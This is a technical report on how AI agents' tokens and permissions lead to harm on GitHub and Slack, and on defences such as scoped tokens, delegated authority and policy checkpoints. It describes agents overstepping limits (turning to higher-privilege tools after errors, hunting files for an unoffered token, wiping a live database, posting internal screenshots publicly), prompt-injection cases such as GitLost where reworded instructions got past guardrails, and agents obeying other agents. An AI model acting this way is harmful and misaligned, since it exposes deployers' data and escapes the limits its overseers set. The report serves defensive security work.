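| Model | Yang and colleagues | Rerun, same measure | Rerun, any use of a higher-privilege tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
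| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The count of six is unreliable because the rerun included four of those models and only two stayed above 30%. The two studies used different model settings and tool orders, which may explain some of the difference. In the rerun, Llama also often responded to its first error by calling a tool that did not exist, which ended the scenario.

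However, the original measure misses many cases of unnecessary privilege. It doesn't count an agent's use of a higher-privilege tool after each ordinary tool has failed once, even if a retry would have worked. Including these cases raises Kimi K2.5's rate from 18.0% to 87.3%.

Tool errors cause most use of higher-privilege tools, at least in the smaller Qwen models. When every tool worked the first time, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2. It chose a higher-privilege tool first in five scenarios, but in 13 it tried one ordinary tool beforehand, and in 35 it tried two.

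Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a standard test of harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model to follow the principle of least privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Parkinson and colleagues tried simpler remedies. Telling Qwen3.5-397B to prefer low-privilege tools and labeling each tool with its privilege level reduced the rate on the original measure from 38.4% to 2.9%. But the model still used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks this way, but PocketOS needed its agent to stop and report an error.

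These tests are simulations with short tasks and interchangeable tools. They also measure only which of the offered tools an agent picks, whereas PocketOS's agent searched the files for a token nobody had offered it. A low score doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in these tests, but it caused harm in 26% of Wang and colleagues' sessions that had a hazard and no attacker. This is likely because Yang and colleagues' tool descriptions make the extra power fairly plain, while the danger is harder to see in an ordinary command that happens to wipe a live database.

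### Accidental damage on GitHub and Slack

The best-documented accident on GitHub itself is a leak. *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026 by the security company Glow, reports more than 13,000 internal images in public repositories, posted by developers at over 300 organisations. The developers had asked coding agents to show reviewers that a visual change worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents were using the command line, so some of them put the screenshots in a public repository instead.

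At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

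The sequence of events was much the same as at PocketOS. The agent lacked an upload feature and wrongly turned to public hosting, using a credential that could create repositories in the developer's account. People create public repositories all the time, so GitHub had no reason to refuse. Deleting the repository afterwards does not remove copies that others have downloaded.

A fine-grained token restricted to the company's repositories would have blocked this route, unless the agent could find another login on the laptop. Monitoring the company's GitHub organisation would have missed most of the leaks, because in 93% of cases the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames.

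Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 5. Glow asked the agent to change a header's colour in a private copy of the game Minesweeper and show the result, and the agent created a public repository for the screenshots. Wang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the leak. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol three times each, and neither agent published anything. Six runs are too few to rule the behaviour out, particularly because the models were different from the one Glow tested.

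Glow, which sells security products, did not name the organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*), so outsiders cannot easily check the total. About a third of the organisations had developers using gitshot, a tool for publishing screenshots, and some of those developers may have uploaded images themselves. The lab test and the detailed cases make the mechanism credible, but the figure of 13,000 is less certain.

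There appears to be no comparably well-documented case of an agent accidentally causing damage on Slack. This is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because a company can delete a misdirected message and has little reason to publicise the mistake.

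## How outsiders use an agent's access

The accidents at PocketOS and in the Glow report happened without an attacker. An outsider can exploit an agent's access in two ways. They can steer the agent through prompt injection, so that it does the harm with a token it still holds, or they can take the token or the account that controls the agent and use the access directly.

An agent steered by an outsider still runs inside the deployer's framework, so any checks and approval rules there still apply to its calls. Someone with a stolen bearer token can bypass those checks by sending requests straight to the service. But the thief's requests are easier for the deployer or the service to notice because they usually come from an unfamiliar machine, while a steered agent's requests come from the usual place with the usual token.

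### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a team write instructions in plain English and have an agent carry them out through GitHub Actions, for example to sort new issues or update documentation. In July 2026, while the product was still in preview, the security company Noma showed that a stranger could use such an agent to publish the contents of a private repository. *GitLost*, by Levi, is Noma's account of the finding.

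Noma's test workflow ran in a public repository whenever somebody assigned an issue there. The agent read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting but included a request for files. After an automated rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README (the file that introduces a project) from a private repository and a public one, then posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the issue also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

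GitHub had guardrails meant to make the model refuse the planted instruction. They blocked it when it stood alone, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), but a small change in wording led the model to treat it as part of its existing task. The researchers found that wording by trying variations, and an attacker could do the same because opening another issue takes little effort.

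Noma owned all the repositories in the test, so no real organisation lost data. Noma sells security products for agents, but it published the workflow run and the issue, so readers can check the main claim.

The exposure of organisations using Agentic Workflows was narrower than Levi suggests in writing that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository and wait. By default, GitHub lets the agent read only the current repository and public ones, and a deployer must supply another token for it to read other private repositories. The attack also depended on a person or an automated rule assigning the issue, although Levi reports that it worked with other triggers too.

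GitHub's default settings do little to limit an agent once the deployer has given it a broad token. A setting called `allowed-repos` can restrict which repositories the agent reads, but it defaults to "all" if the deployer leaves it out. All of the harm in this case came from the token's breadth, because with a token for the public repository alone, the agent could have leaked only a file that was already public.

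### Why read access and a public reply were enough

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the three conditions for this kind of leak the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The leak doesn't require permission to change code. Noma's agent only had to post a reply, which was its job, and the reply was public.

Read-only access stops an agent from deleting or overwriting data, but it doesn't keep that data confidential if outsiders can see the agent's answers. GitHub treats posting a comment as a write, so a deployer could prevent leaks through comments by forbidding them, but an agent meant to answer issues then couldn't do its job.

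In the set-up GitHub recommends, the agent has read-only permissions, and a separate job cleans its text and posts the comment. According to GitHub, the cleaning redacts secrets and filters links. A paragraph from a private README contains neither, so the cleaning would probably not remove it.

Four months before Noma's post, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned that a prompt-injected agent could collect credentials and hide them in public issues and comments. GitHub's first measure was to isolate the agent in a container with restricted internet access. This blocks uploads to an attacker's website, but not comments that the workflow is supposed to post.

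Another GitHub protection removes malicious instructions before the agent reads them. In public repositories, a filter automatically hides content written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator. It is unclear whether the filter was active in Noma's test, or whether the account that opened the issue counted as an outsider. GitHub tells deployers to turn the filter off for workflows that sort issues from all users. An agent that labels bug reports from the public has to read them, so it can't rely on the filter even though it faces the greatest risk.

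### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and proposed a documentation note about sharing keys between repositories. Shortly after the disclosure, The Next Web reported in *‘GitLost’* that GitHub had not added the note or replied to questions from The Register, another news site.

By the end of July, GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, according to Callahan's *GitLost* (2026), a news report. It had not issued a security advisory or a public statement. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's newsletter, also mentions the update. Callahan lists four measures that GitHub recommends:

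- limit each agent's token to a single repository
- limit what public-facing workflows can write
- restrict whose content the agent acts on
- have a person review the output

The first of these would have been enough to keep Noma's private README from leaking, whatever the model did, while the others still let the agent reach the private data.

On 12 July, six days after Levi's post, GitHub merged a code change that lets deployers opt out of protections against data flowing from private repositories to public places. This implies that the protections are on by default. A stricter mode rejects the blanket opt-out. The change doesn't mention GitLost, so it may not have been a response to Noma. If the protections work as described, a deployer would now probably have to disable them deliberately to recreate Noma's workflow.

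These defaults now affect many more people because Agentic Workflows left preview on 28 October 2026 and is available for every repository on github.com (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

### The 2025 GitHub MCP demonstration

In May 2025, before GitLost, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar attack. They planted instructions in an issue in a public repository. Then, acting as the repository's owner, they asked an agent connected through GitHub's MCP server to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, collected information from the owner's private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository.

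BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) reports that the leaked material included personal plans, salary details and the names of private repositories. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time.

The 2025 attack required more than GitLost did. Its agent opened a pull request, which takes more permission than a comment, and acted only after its user asked a question. That user could have stopped the leak if the framework had shown each call and waited for approval. The agent in GitLost ran after an automated trigger, with no user present to approve its calls.

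BeyondMachines argues that GitHub cannot fix the problem by patching its server. This seems right, at least while the server checks each call separately, because the user was entitled both to read a private file and to open a pull request. The harm came from doing one after the other. BeyondMachines recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. If the agent had been limited to the one public repository it was asked about, it would have had nothing private to publish.

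Three months later, GitHub (2025) announced secret scanning for the MCP server to detect things like passwords and tokens. GitHub warned that this won't stop leaks of other data. A scanner like this would probably have missed much of what leaked in May, because information such as someone's salary doesn't look like a password.

### Injection through Slack

The best-known prompt injection case on Slack involves the company's own assistant, Slack AI, which answers questions using messages the asker is allowed to read. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker with an account in the same workspace could use the assistant to steal an API key from a private channel. The attacker posted instructions in a public channel. When a colleague later asked Slack AI about the key, the assistant drew on both messages and answered with a link whose address contained the key.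 Clicking the link would have sent the key to the attacker.

PromptArmor said Slack initially considered its evidence insufficient and replied that messages in public channels are searchable by design. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack said it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack AI only displayed an answer, and the victim's click would have leaked the data. Because Slack AI did not post or change anything, this is an even clearer case than GitLost of a leak without write permission.

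Narrower permissions would have helped less here than on GitHub, because the colleague was allowed to read both messages. The attack was easy because the search included public channels the colleague had never joined, so the attacker could put the instructions where nobody was likely to see them. Limiting the search to channels the user belongs to would have made the attack harder, but it would also have made the search somewhat less useful.

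### Taking over the account: Hacktron and OpenAI

In late July 2026, researchers at the security startup Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code through an employee's coding agent, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how they did it.

The researchers started with OpenAI's community forum, where a flaw in the handling of uploaded images let them run their own code on the forum's server. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a misconfiguration in OpenAI's sign-in system let the researchers use the forum to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had done so. One account belonged to an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub organisation.

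The researchers used that connection to open one harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. They stopped there and did not read the source code. The whole process took less than 72 hours. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron first reported the problem.

Codex treated the researchers as its user, and opening a pull request is an ordinary user request, so they didn't have to trick a model or copy a GitHub token. Hiding strangers' comments from the agent would not have helped. An approval prompt might not have helped either, because the attacker could be the one answering it. Even a token that expires after an hour gives little protection if the connection automatically fetches a new one.

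The monorepo made the access much broader. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so an agent that needs to read one directory of a monorepo can read all of them. Plumb notes that GitHub can require reviews before anyone merges a change, but those rules don't limit what an account can read. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, suggests keeping code in separate repositories when it belongs on different sides of a trust boundary.

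Other connected services could have widened the damage. The researchers wrote that they could theoretically have reached "GitHub, Slack and emails", because people connect these to Codex and ChatGPT. They did not test this, so it shows only which services such an account may be connected to. Each service an employee connects to an agent adds to what an attacker gains from that account.

### Stealing the tokens: Codex and Drift

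Attackers can also use planted text to steal a token. A flaw in Codex, which OpenAI has since fixed, let attackers run a command by putting it in the name of a GitHub branch. Codex did not sanitize the name before using it, so the command could steal the developer's GitHub OAuth token, according to OECD's *OpenAI Codex Flaw Exposed GitHub Credentials via Command Injection* (2026). Ordinary software ran the command, without any decision by the model.

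Because the token had broad access, its theft also put the developer's private repositories at risk. BeyondTrust, the security company whose report SecurityWeek covers, describes coding agents as "live execution environments with access to sensitive credentials". If an agent runs commands where it keeps its token, an attacker may be able to use any flaw of this kind to steal the token.

Researchers only demonstrated the Codex attack, but the theft of Drift's tokens had real victims. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Its customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers stole the OAuth and refresh tokens for these connections. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

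*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google threat report, dates the main campaign to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers used Drift's tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords, Amazon Web Services keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

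Larsen and colleagues do not list the tokens' scopes, but the attackers' queries included users, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. Broad access probably did the most damage through the support cases, since customers often paste passwords and keys into requests for help. A stolen token therefore exposes every credential stored in the data it can read, and attackers can use those credentials to reach systems that Drift never had access to.

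The attackers also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation. The attackers and the software were the same as in the Salesforce theft, but the narrower connection kept the damage small.

On 28 August, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, which would include any Slack tokens. Slack tokens do not expire by default, so a customer who ignored the advice could have left one working indefinitely. The report does not list Slack among the affected services, so it does not establish that the attackers used any Slack connections.

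### Which safeguards help against which attack

| Safeguard | Outsider steers the agent | Outsider takes the token or account |
|---|---|---|
| Access to fewer repositories or records | The agent has less to leak | The thief has less to read |
| Read-only access | Prevents changes but not leaks | Prevents changes but not leaks |
| Hiding strangers' content from the agent | Removes the planted instructions | No effect once the theft has happened |
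| Training the model to refuse | Works some of the time | No effect on a stolen token, and little on a stolen account |
| Checking or approving each call in the framework | Can stop the leak | A stolen token bypasses it, and the thief may control the approvals on a stolen account |
| Keeping the token where the agent can't read it | Little effect, because the agent's tools still work | Prevents theft through the agent, but not from the company that stores the token |
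| Short expiry | Little effect during a run | Limits the theft, unless the thief can renew the token |
| Accepting the token only from known machines | No effect | Stops most uses of a stolen token, but not of a stolen account |

Reducing what the token can reach is the only measure in the table that limits leaks in both columns. It works even when the deployer doesn't know which attack to expect, whereas most of the others require the deployer to predict how the attacker will get in. Resisting prompt injection, for example, would not have protected a company from the Drift theft, because nobody attacked a model.

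Detection also differs. Larsen and colleagues published the program names and IP addresses that the Drift attackers used, including several exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Customers could search for these in their logs, which survived even though the attackers had deleted records of their query jobs. After an attack like GitLost, a similar search would find only the company's own agent, so an investigator would have to read what the agent posted and compare it with the task.

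Revoking the token ends either kind of attack, but it does not recover what has already leaked. Google therefore told Drift's customers to search their Salesforce records for exposed keys and passwords and replace those too.

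## What changes when several agents share credentials

A deployer can give every agent a narrow token and still have a dangerous system, because agents send each other tasks. Suppose a company runs three agents. Agent A reads a Slack channel where customers and staff report problems. Agent B fixes bugs and has a GitHub token that can write to one repository. Agent C posts release news in a Slack channel for customers. A can send tasks to B, and B can send tasks to C.

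```
Slack post → A → B → repository
                 B → C → customer channel
```

Agent A has no GitHub token, but if someone posts in the reports channel that the login page is broken and suggests a fix, A may pass this on to agent B, which may carry it out. Anyone who can post in that channel may therefore be able to change the code.

### Held and reachable authority

An agent's held authority is whatever its own tokens permit. Its reachable authority also includes what it can get done through other agents:

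**reachable(A) = held(A) ∪ held(every agent that A's messages can reach)**

The symbol ∪ means "everything in any of these". An agent's messages can reach another agent directly or through agents in between.

| Agent | Held authority | Reachable authority |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read the reports channel | Read the reports channel, write to the repository, post to customers |
| B | Write to the repository | Write to the repository, post to customers |
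| C | Post to customers | Post to customers |

Agent A looks the most harmless but has the most reachable authority. Like the agent in GitLost, it reads text from strangers. If Agent C could also message Agent A, all three agents would have the same reachable authority.

Reachable authority is an upper limit, since B might refuse a task or the framework might block it. Working it out is still useful because a review of each agent's token would find nothing wrong here. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and where it can go. The path from the Slack post to the repository appears only in the second graph. Shared memory and files belong in that graph too, because one agent can write something there that another later acts on.

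### Do agents obey each other?

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated the problem in a system where agents broadcast messages to one another. They installed a search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the trusted agent that controlled the lock received the message and called the unlocking tool. The attack also worked when they planted the instruction in content that an honest search agent retrieved.

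Their defence, SEAgent, draws a graph of each run and blocks forbidden paths, such as one from an unverified agent through other agents to a sensitive tool. It stopped the lock attack, but the multi-agent evidence is a case study, and the paper's 0% attack success rate comes from single-agent benchmarks. The researchers left the security rules off in the multi-agent performance tests because the tools were simulated, so it is unknown how often such rules would block legitimate handovers between agents.

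*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether 18 models would run a malicious program when the request came from different sources. Seventeen did so when the request came in the user's prompt, 15 when it came from a planted document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. These models are now well over a year old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the comparison suggests that models were most likely to comply with malicious requests from other agents.

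Part of the reason may be that many frameworks present a delegated task to the sub-agent as a user's message, so the sub-agent can treat text from an untrusted file as a user's request. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that used this weakness to achieve all 13 of the study's harmful objectives on six coding-agent products. The attacks also succeeded against the automatic model review available in three of the products, because the reviewing model also relied on the misleading label that marked the text as a user's message.

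A reviewing agent can also block too many safe tasks. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a pipeline of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviews each task, and an executor that carries it out. The pipeline ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. When the researcher passed on a document containing a fake approval, no unsafe task got through, even without other defences, but the validator also blocked 59% of the safe tasks. He and colleagues' attack succeeded, and this one probably failed because the validator's job was to judge the text rather than carry it out.

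In a second attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. Every unsafe task then ran, which the set-up more or less guaranteed. Adding a signed token and an independent policy check stopped all of them, even though the validator was still compromised. In a smaller test, the signed token alone did not stop an attacker who had the signing key, but the policy check alone did. The policy initially used the same labels the researchers used to score the tasks, but a separate handwritten list of permitted actions gave the same result.

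### Three ways to hand out access

The simplest arrangement is for all the agents to share one token. In the example, A would then have write access to the repository and could damage it without B's help. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated this arrangement in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with a shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with a token limited to its task.

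Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. Their 8,100 figure follows directly from giving every agent a token for everything. Their more useful point is that each service a deployer adds to a shared token increases what every agent can damage, while the damage possible with a token limited to one task stays the same.

The second arrangement, shown in the table above, gives each agent its own identity and token, as AWS's *Design principles* recommends. It limits the authority each agent holds but not the tasks that agents send each other.

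In the third arrangement, an agent passes on part of its own authority with each task. The OAuth standard for this is token exchange (RFC 8693). Suppose a developer asks an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work, to fix a bug. The orchestrator has a token that represents the developer's approval. Before involving B, it sends this token to the authorization server and asks for a new one with only the scopes B needs. B then presents the new token to the service.

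The new token can identify both the developer and, in a field called `act`, the agent acting for them. If B exchanges its token again for another sub-agent, the `act` fields nest, so the last token lists the whole chain. Another field, `may_act`, specifies who may act on someone's behalf.

But recording a chain of agents does not reduce their permissions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that token exchange does not itself calculate and enforce a narrower scope at each step. The server therefore needs an additional rule:

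**permissions(sub-agent) ⊆ permissions(parent)**

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. Muruaga enforces this by taking the intersection of the parent's scope and the scope allowed for the sub-agent's role, so the sub-agent can receive only permissions that the parent has and the role allows.

The rule has to cover more than permission names. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a sub-agent's token must be for the same action and resource as its parent's, allow no more calls, and expire no later. It must also allow fewer further handovers, so the chain eventually ends. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the rule to purposes and destinations as well. An orchestrator that can send a contract summary to the user or to internal systems can create a formatting agent that sends it only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to let the formatting agent send the summary to an outside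 web address, the system rejects the request before that agent starts.

In the three-agent example, the Slack attack would fail if B used only the authority that came with each task. A has no GitHub permission to pass on, so B could not write to the repository on A's behalf. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. But if the company wants Slack reports to start code changes automatically, it has to give A some write permission to pass on, and an attacker could then exploit that permission with a planted message. A safer design would have A record the report and a developer start B, so that the permission comes from the developer.

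Delegated tokens also don't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as the private read and public post in the GitHub MCP demonstration.

Deployers will mostly have to build this arrangement themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits delegated authority by default. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. MCP does better because it ties each token to a particular server, but it does not narrow permissions when one agent hands work to another.

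On GitHub, a deployer could approximate delegated tokens with a broker, an ordinary program that holds a GitHub App's key and requests a separate installation token for each sub-agent. The broker would have to ensure that each sub-agent's token grants no more than its parent's, because GitHub checks the request against what the installation allows, not against the parent's token.

### Audit logs and revocation

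| Arrangement | What the logs can show | What revocation does |
|---|---|---|
| One shared token | That one of the agents acted | Stops every agent's access at once |
| One identity per agent | Which agent acted, but not who asked it to | Stops one agent, but not tasks it has already passed on |
| Delegated tokens | The whole chain from person to agent, if something records it | Can stop an agent and everything below it, if something checks for revocation on each request |

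With separate identities, an investigator could trace a bad change in the repository to B, but would need the framework's record of messages between agents to find the Slack post behind it. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker avoids this problem by logging the delegation chain with every tool call. A deployer using such a broker with GitHub would probably still have to match the broker's log to GitHub's.

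Revoking a parent's token does not automatically revoke the tokens derived from it. Dantuluri and Sundi read RFC 8693 as having no mechanism for this, so their broker checks each call and refuses any token whose parent has been revoked. *AGENTCAP* also checks for revocation before each action, even though a program can verify its tokens' signatures without contacting the issuer.

Sub-agents may also keep running after their supervisor has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls these sub-agents "orphaned instances" and argues that a change in permissions must interrupt agents mid-task. Checking permissions only at the start would let an orphaned agent finish a long job with authority its deployer has withdrawn.

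### OpenClaw: one gateway, one trust boundary

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people run on their own computers or servers and control through chat apps. Its central program, the gateway, manages the agents and their access to tools. OpenClaw treats each gateway as a trust boundary, meant for one person or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its access to tools, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways.

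According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, by default every agent on a gateway can message every other agent, and agents outside a sandbox can also read each other's conversations, including those with other users. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) warned in September that an upgrade would let agents read each other's conversations this way wherever the deployer had left the settings blank. If the company in the example ran its three agents on one gateway with these defaults, each agent could reach everything the others held.

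This design makes sense as long as everyone who can influence an agent is trusted. But Agent A reads messages from customers, who are untrusted and can reach every other agent on the gateway through it. OpenClaw tells deployers to assume that the model can be manipulated, which is a good reason to change the default for any agent that reads outside content.

In OpenClaw, a deployer can turn off messaging between agents or list the agents that may take part. The list does not specify which agents may contact each other. If A, B and C are all on it, A can contact C directly, even if the deployer wanted A's requests to go through B. An empty list means no restriction. OpenClaw removes deleted agents from the list, so deleting the last agent on it reopens messaging to all agents.

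### Claude Tag: permissions that add up

Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta, lets people in a Slack channel give Claude work. It acts on GitHub through its own GitHub App rather than a user's account. Each private channel has a separate Claude identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one. A company may therefore have many Claude identities with overlapping access.

Administrators group permissions into bundles, which they can attach to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. The security company Pluto Security reports that repository permissions from these levels add up. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* confirms this:

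**repositories(channel) = Slack-wide grants ∪ workspace grants ∪ channel grants**

A Claude Tag channel inherits every repository granted across Slack, and attaching a bundle to the channel can only add more. This differs from delegated tokens, which can't gain permissions as they are passed down. If an administrator grants 50 repositories across Slack and then attaches a bundle containing one of them to a channel, that channel still has access to all 50. To narrow the channel's access, the administrator has to remove the Slack-wide grant.

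Credentials for other services follow a different rule. If two bundles contain credentials for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrowest level, and if the service rejects that credential, Claude does not try the other. This difference is easy to miss, particularly because Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) says that administrators can override the workspace's baseline for a channel, which is true of credentials but not of repositories.

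Access depends on the channel, not on who is asking. Someone who can't open a repository on GitHub can have Claude read it if the channel has permission. Anyone who joins a public channel gets the access attached to it. Administrators can also attach an access bundle to every channel whose name matches a pattern, and Anthropic warns that anyone who can rename a channel can then make it match. Anthropic plans to check that both the channel and the requesting user have permission, which would prevent this form of the confused deputy problem.

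In Pluto Security's tests, Claude would not read a private Slack channel for someone who wasn't a member, and it refused the planted instructions the researchers tried. But it told a user in one public channel a fact saved in another, where that user had never been. According to Anthropic, Claude also reads notes saved from public channels when it is in a private one. A false "fact" planted in a public channel could therefore influence Claude in a private channel where it has write access to code, although Pluto Security does not report testing that whole path.

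Anthropic says it records every network call made with the agent's credentials, but the log customers can export leaves out Git and MCP traffic. When Pluto Security had Claude create a GitHub issue, the export contained no record of it. An investigator would need to start from GitHub's log and trace the action back to a Slack thread.

Revoking a Claude identity ends its access everywhere that identity was used, though Anthropic notes that running sessions may keep a revoked credential for a short time.

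### When sharing is worth it

Shared access is easier to set up, and it suits some work better. Anthropic gives the example of three engineers and a product manager debugging with one agent, where no single person's permissions are clearly the right ones for the agent to use. A scheduled job may run long after the person who requested it has logged off. Anthropic also reports from its own use that each system it connects to Claude makes the others more useful. The company sells Claude and gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible for work that combines information from several places.

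Strict separation can also cause handovers to fail. Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access* explains that a recurring Claude Tag job skips its run if it can't reach its repository, and turns itself off after three consecutive failures spanning at least an hour.

Ji and colleagues tested how isolating tools affects performance by comparing an ordinary agent with IsolateGPT, which puts each tool behind its own isolated model. On tasks that needed two tools, the ordinary agent got 79% of the tool calls right and IsolateGPT only 37%. IsolateGPT also mistook 18% of these harmless tasks for attacks. SEAgent, which blocks particular paths without isolating each tool, got 71% right and raised no false alarms on the same tasks. This suggests that much of the drop in performance comes from cutting agents off from information they need, and that a deployer can avoid part of it by restricting actions instead.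 Restricting actions can still lower performance, as Muruaga's authorization system did by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two test settings.

Several agents can reasonably share one token when they do the same job on the same data and none of them reads text from outsiders. If five agents review different files in one private repository, separate read-only tokens would make the logs clearer but would barely reduce what each agent can reach. Agents A and B need separate tokens because their jobs differ, but the company must also restrict the connection between them. Otherwise, a stranger's Slack message can still become a task for the agent that writes the code.

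## Keeping tokens away from the model and checking each request

An agent doesn't need to hold a token to get the result of a request. The deployer can give the token to a separate program, which adds it only to requests that the deployer's rules allow. This makes the token harder to steal and lets the deployer enforce limits that can't be set with GitHub's and Slack's scopes.

### Where agents find tokens

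When a user pastes an API key into a chat, the key becomes part of the conversation. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how software may then copy it into logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. Those systems store text for later retrieval, so finding every copy is hard. A planted instruction or an ordinary mistake can later expose any copy.

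A token stored in an environment variable or file stays out of the conversation only until the agent reads it. In GitHub Actions, every process on the virtual machine can normally read the same variables and configuration files. GitHub warns that a prompt-injected agent with a command line can search those files, SSH keys, workflow logs and `/proc`, where Linux shows details of running programs. The common local set-up, in which an MCP server takes its token from an environment variable, has the same weakness if the agent can run commands on that machine.

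### A request without a token

Suppose an agent's job is to label issues in a repository called `acme/shop`. With the token held elsewhere, a request goes through five steps:

1. The agent names an action: add the label "bug" to issue 214 in `acme/shop`. The call contains no token.
2. The call reaches a policy checkpoint, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each request by fixed rules. The platform tells the checkpoint which agent is calling, so an agent can't pass as another by writing a different name in the call.
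3. The checkpoint compares the call with the rules for that agent.
4. If the call passes, a separate component attaches the token and sends the request to GitHub. This component may be part of the same program as the checkpoint, but the agent must not be able to read its memory or files.
5. GitHub's reply comes back the same way. The checkpoint can remove anything the agent shouldn't see, and the agent learns that the label is in place.

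The rules in step 3 might look like this:

| Part of the call | This request | What the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| Service | GitHub | GitHub |
| Method | Add a label | Read issues, add labels |
| Resource | Issue 214 in `acme/shop` | Issues in `acme/shop` |
| Arguments | "bug" | "bug", "question" or "duplicate" |

A GitHub token that can add labels can also close issues, but the checkpoint can refuse to close them.

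*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version of such a checkpoint, which can also narrow a request before sending it, hold a request until somebody approves it, and remove records or fields from the reply. The data owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and an agent's developer can add a policy that can only remove permissions. A call therefore succeeds only if the owner's policy, the agent's policy and the token all allow it.

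For a checkpoint like this to work, somebody has to write a mapping from each tool call to a known action on a known resource. To filter replies, the checkpoint also needs a description of the fields they contain, which most MCP tools don't provide. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers described their output in a form that software can check.

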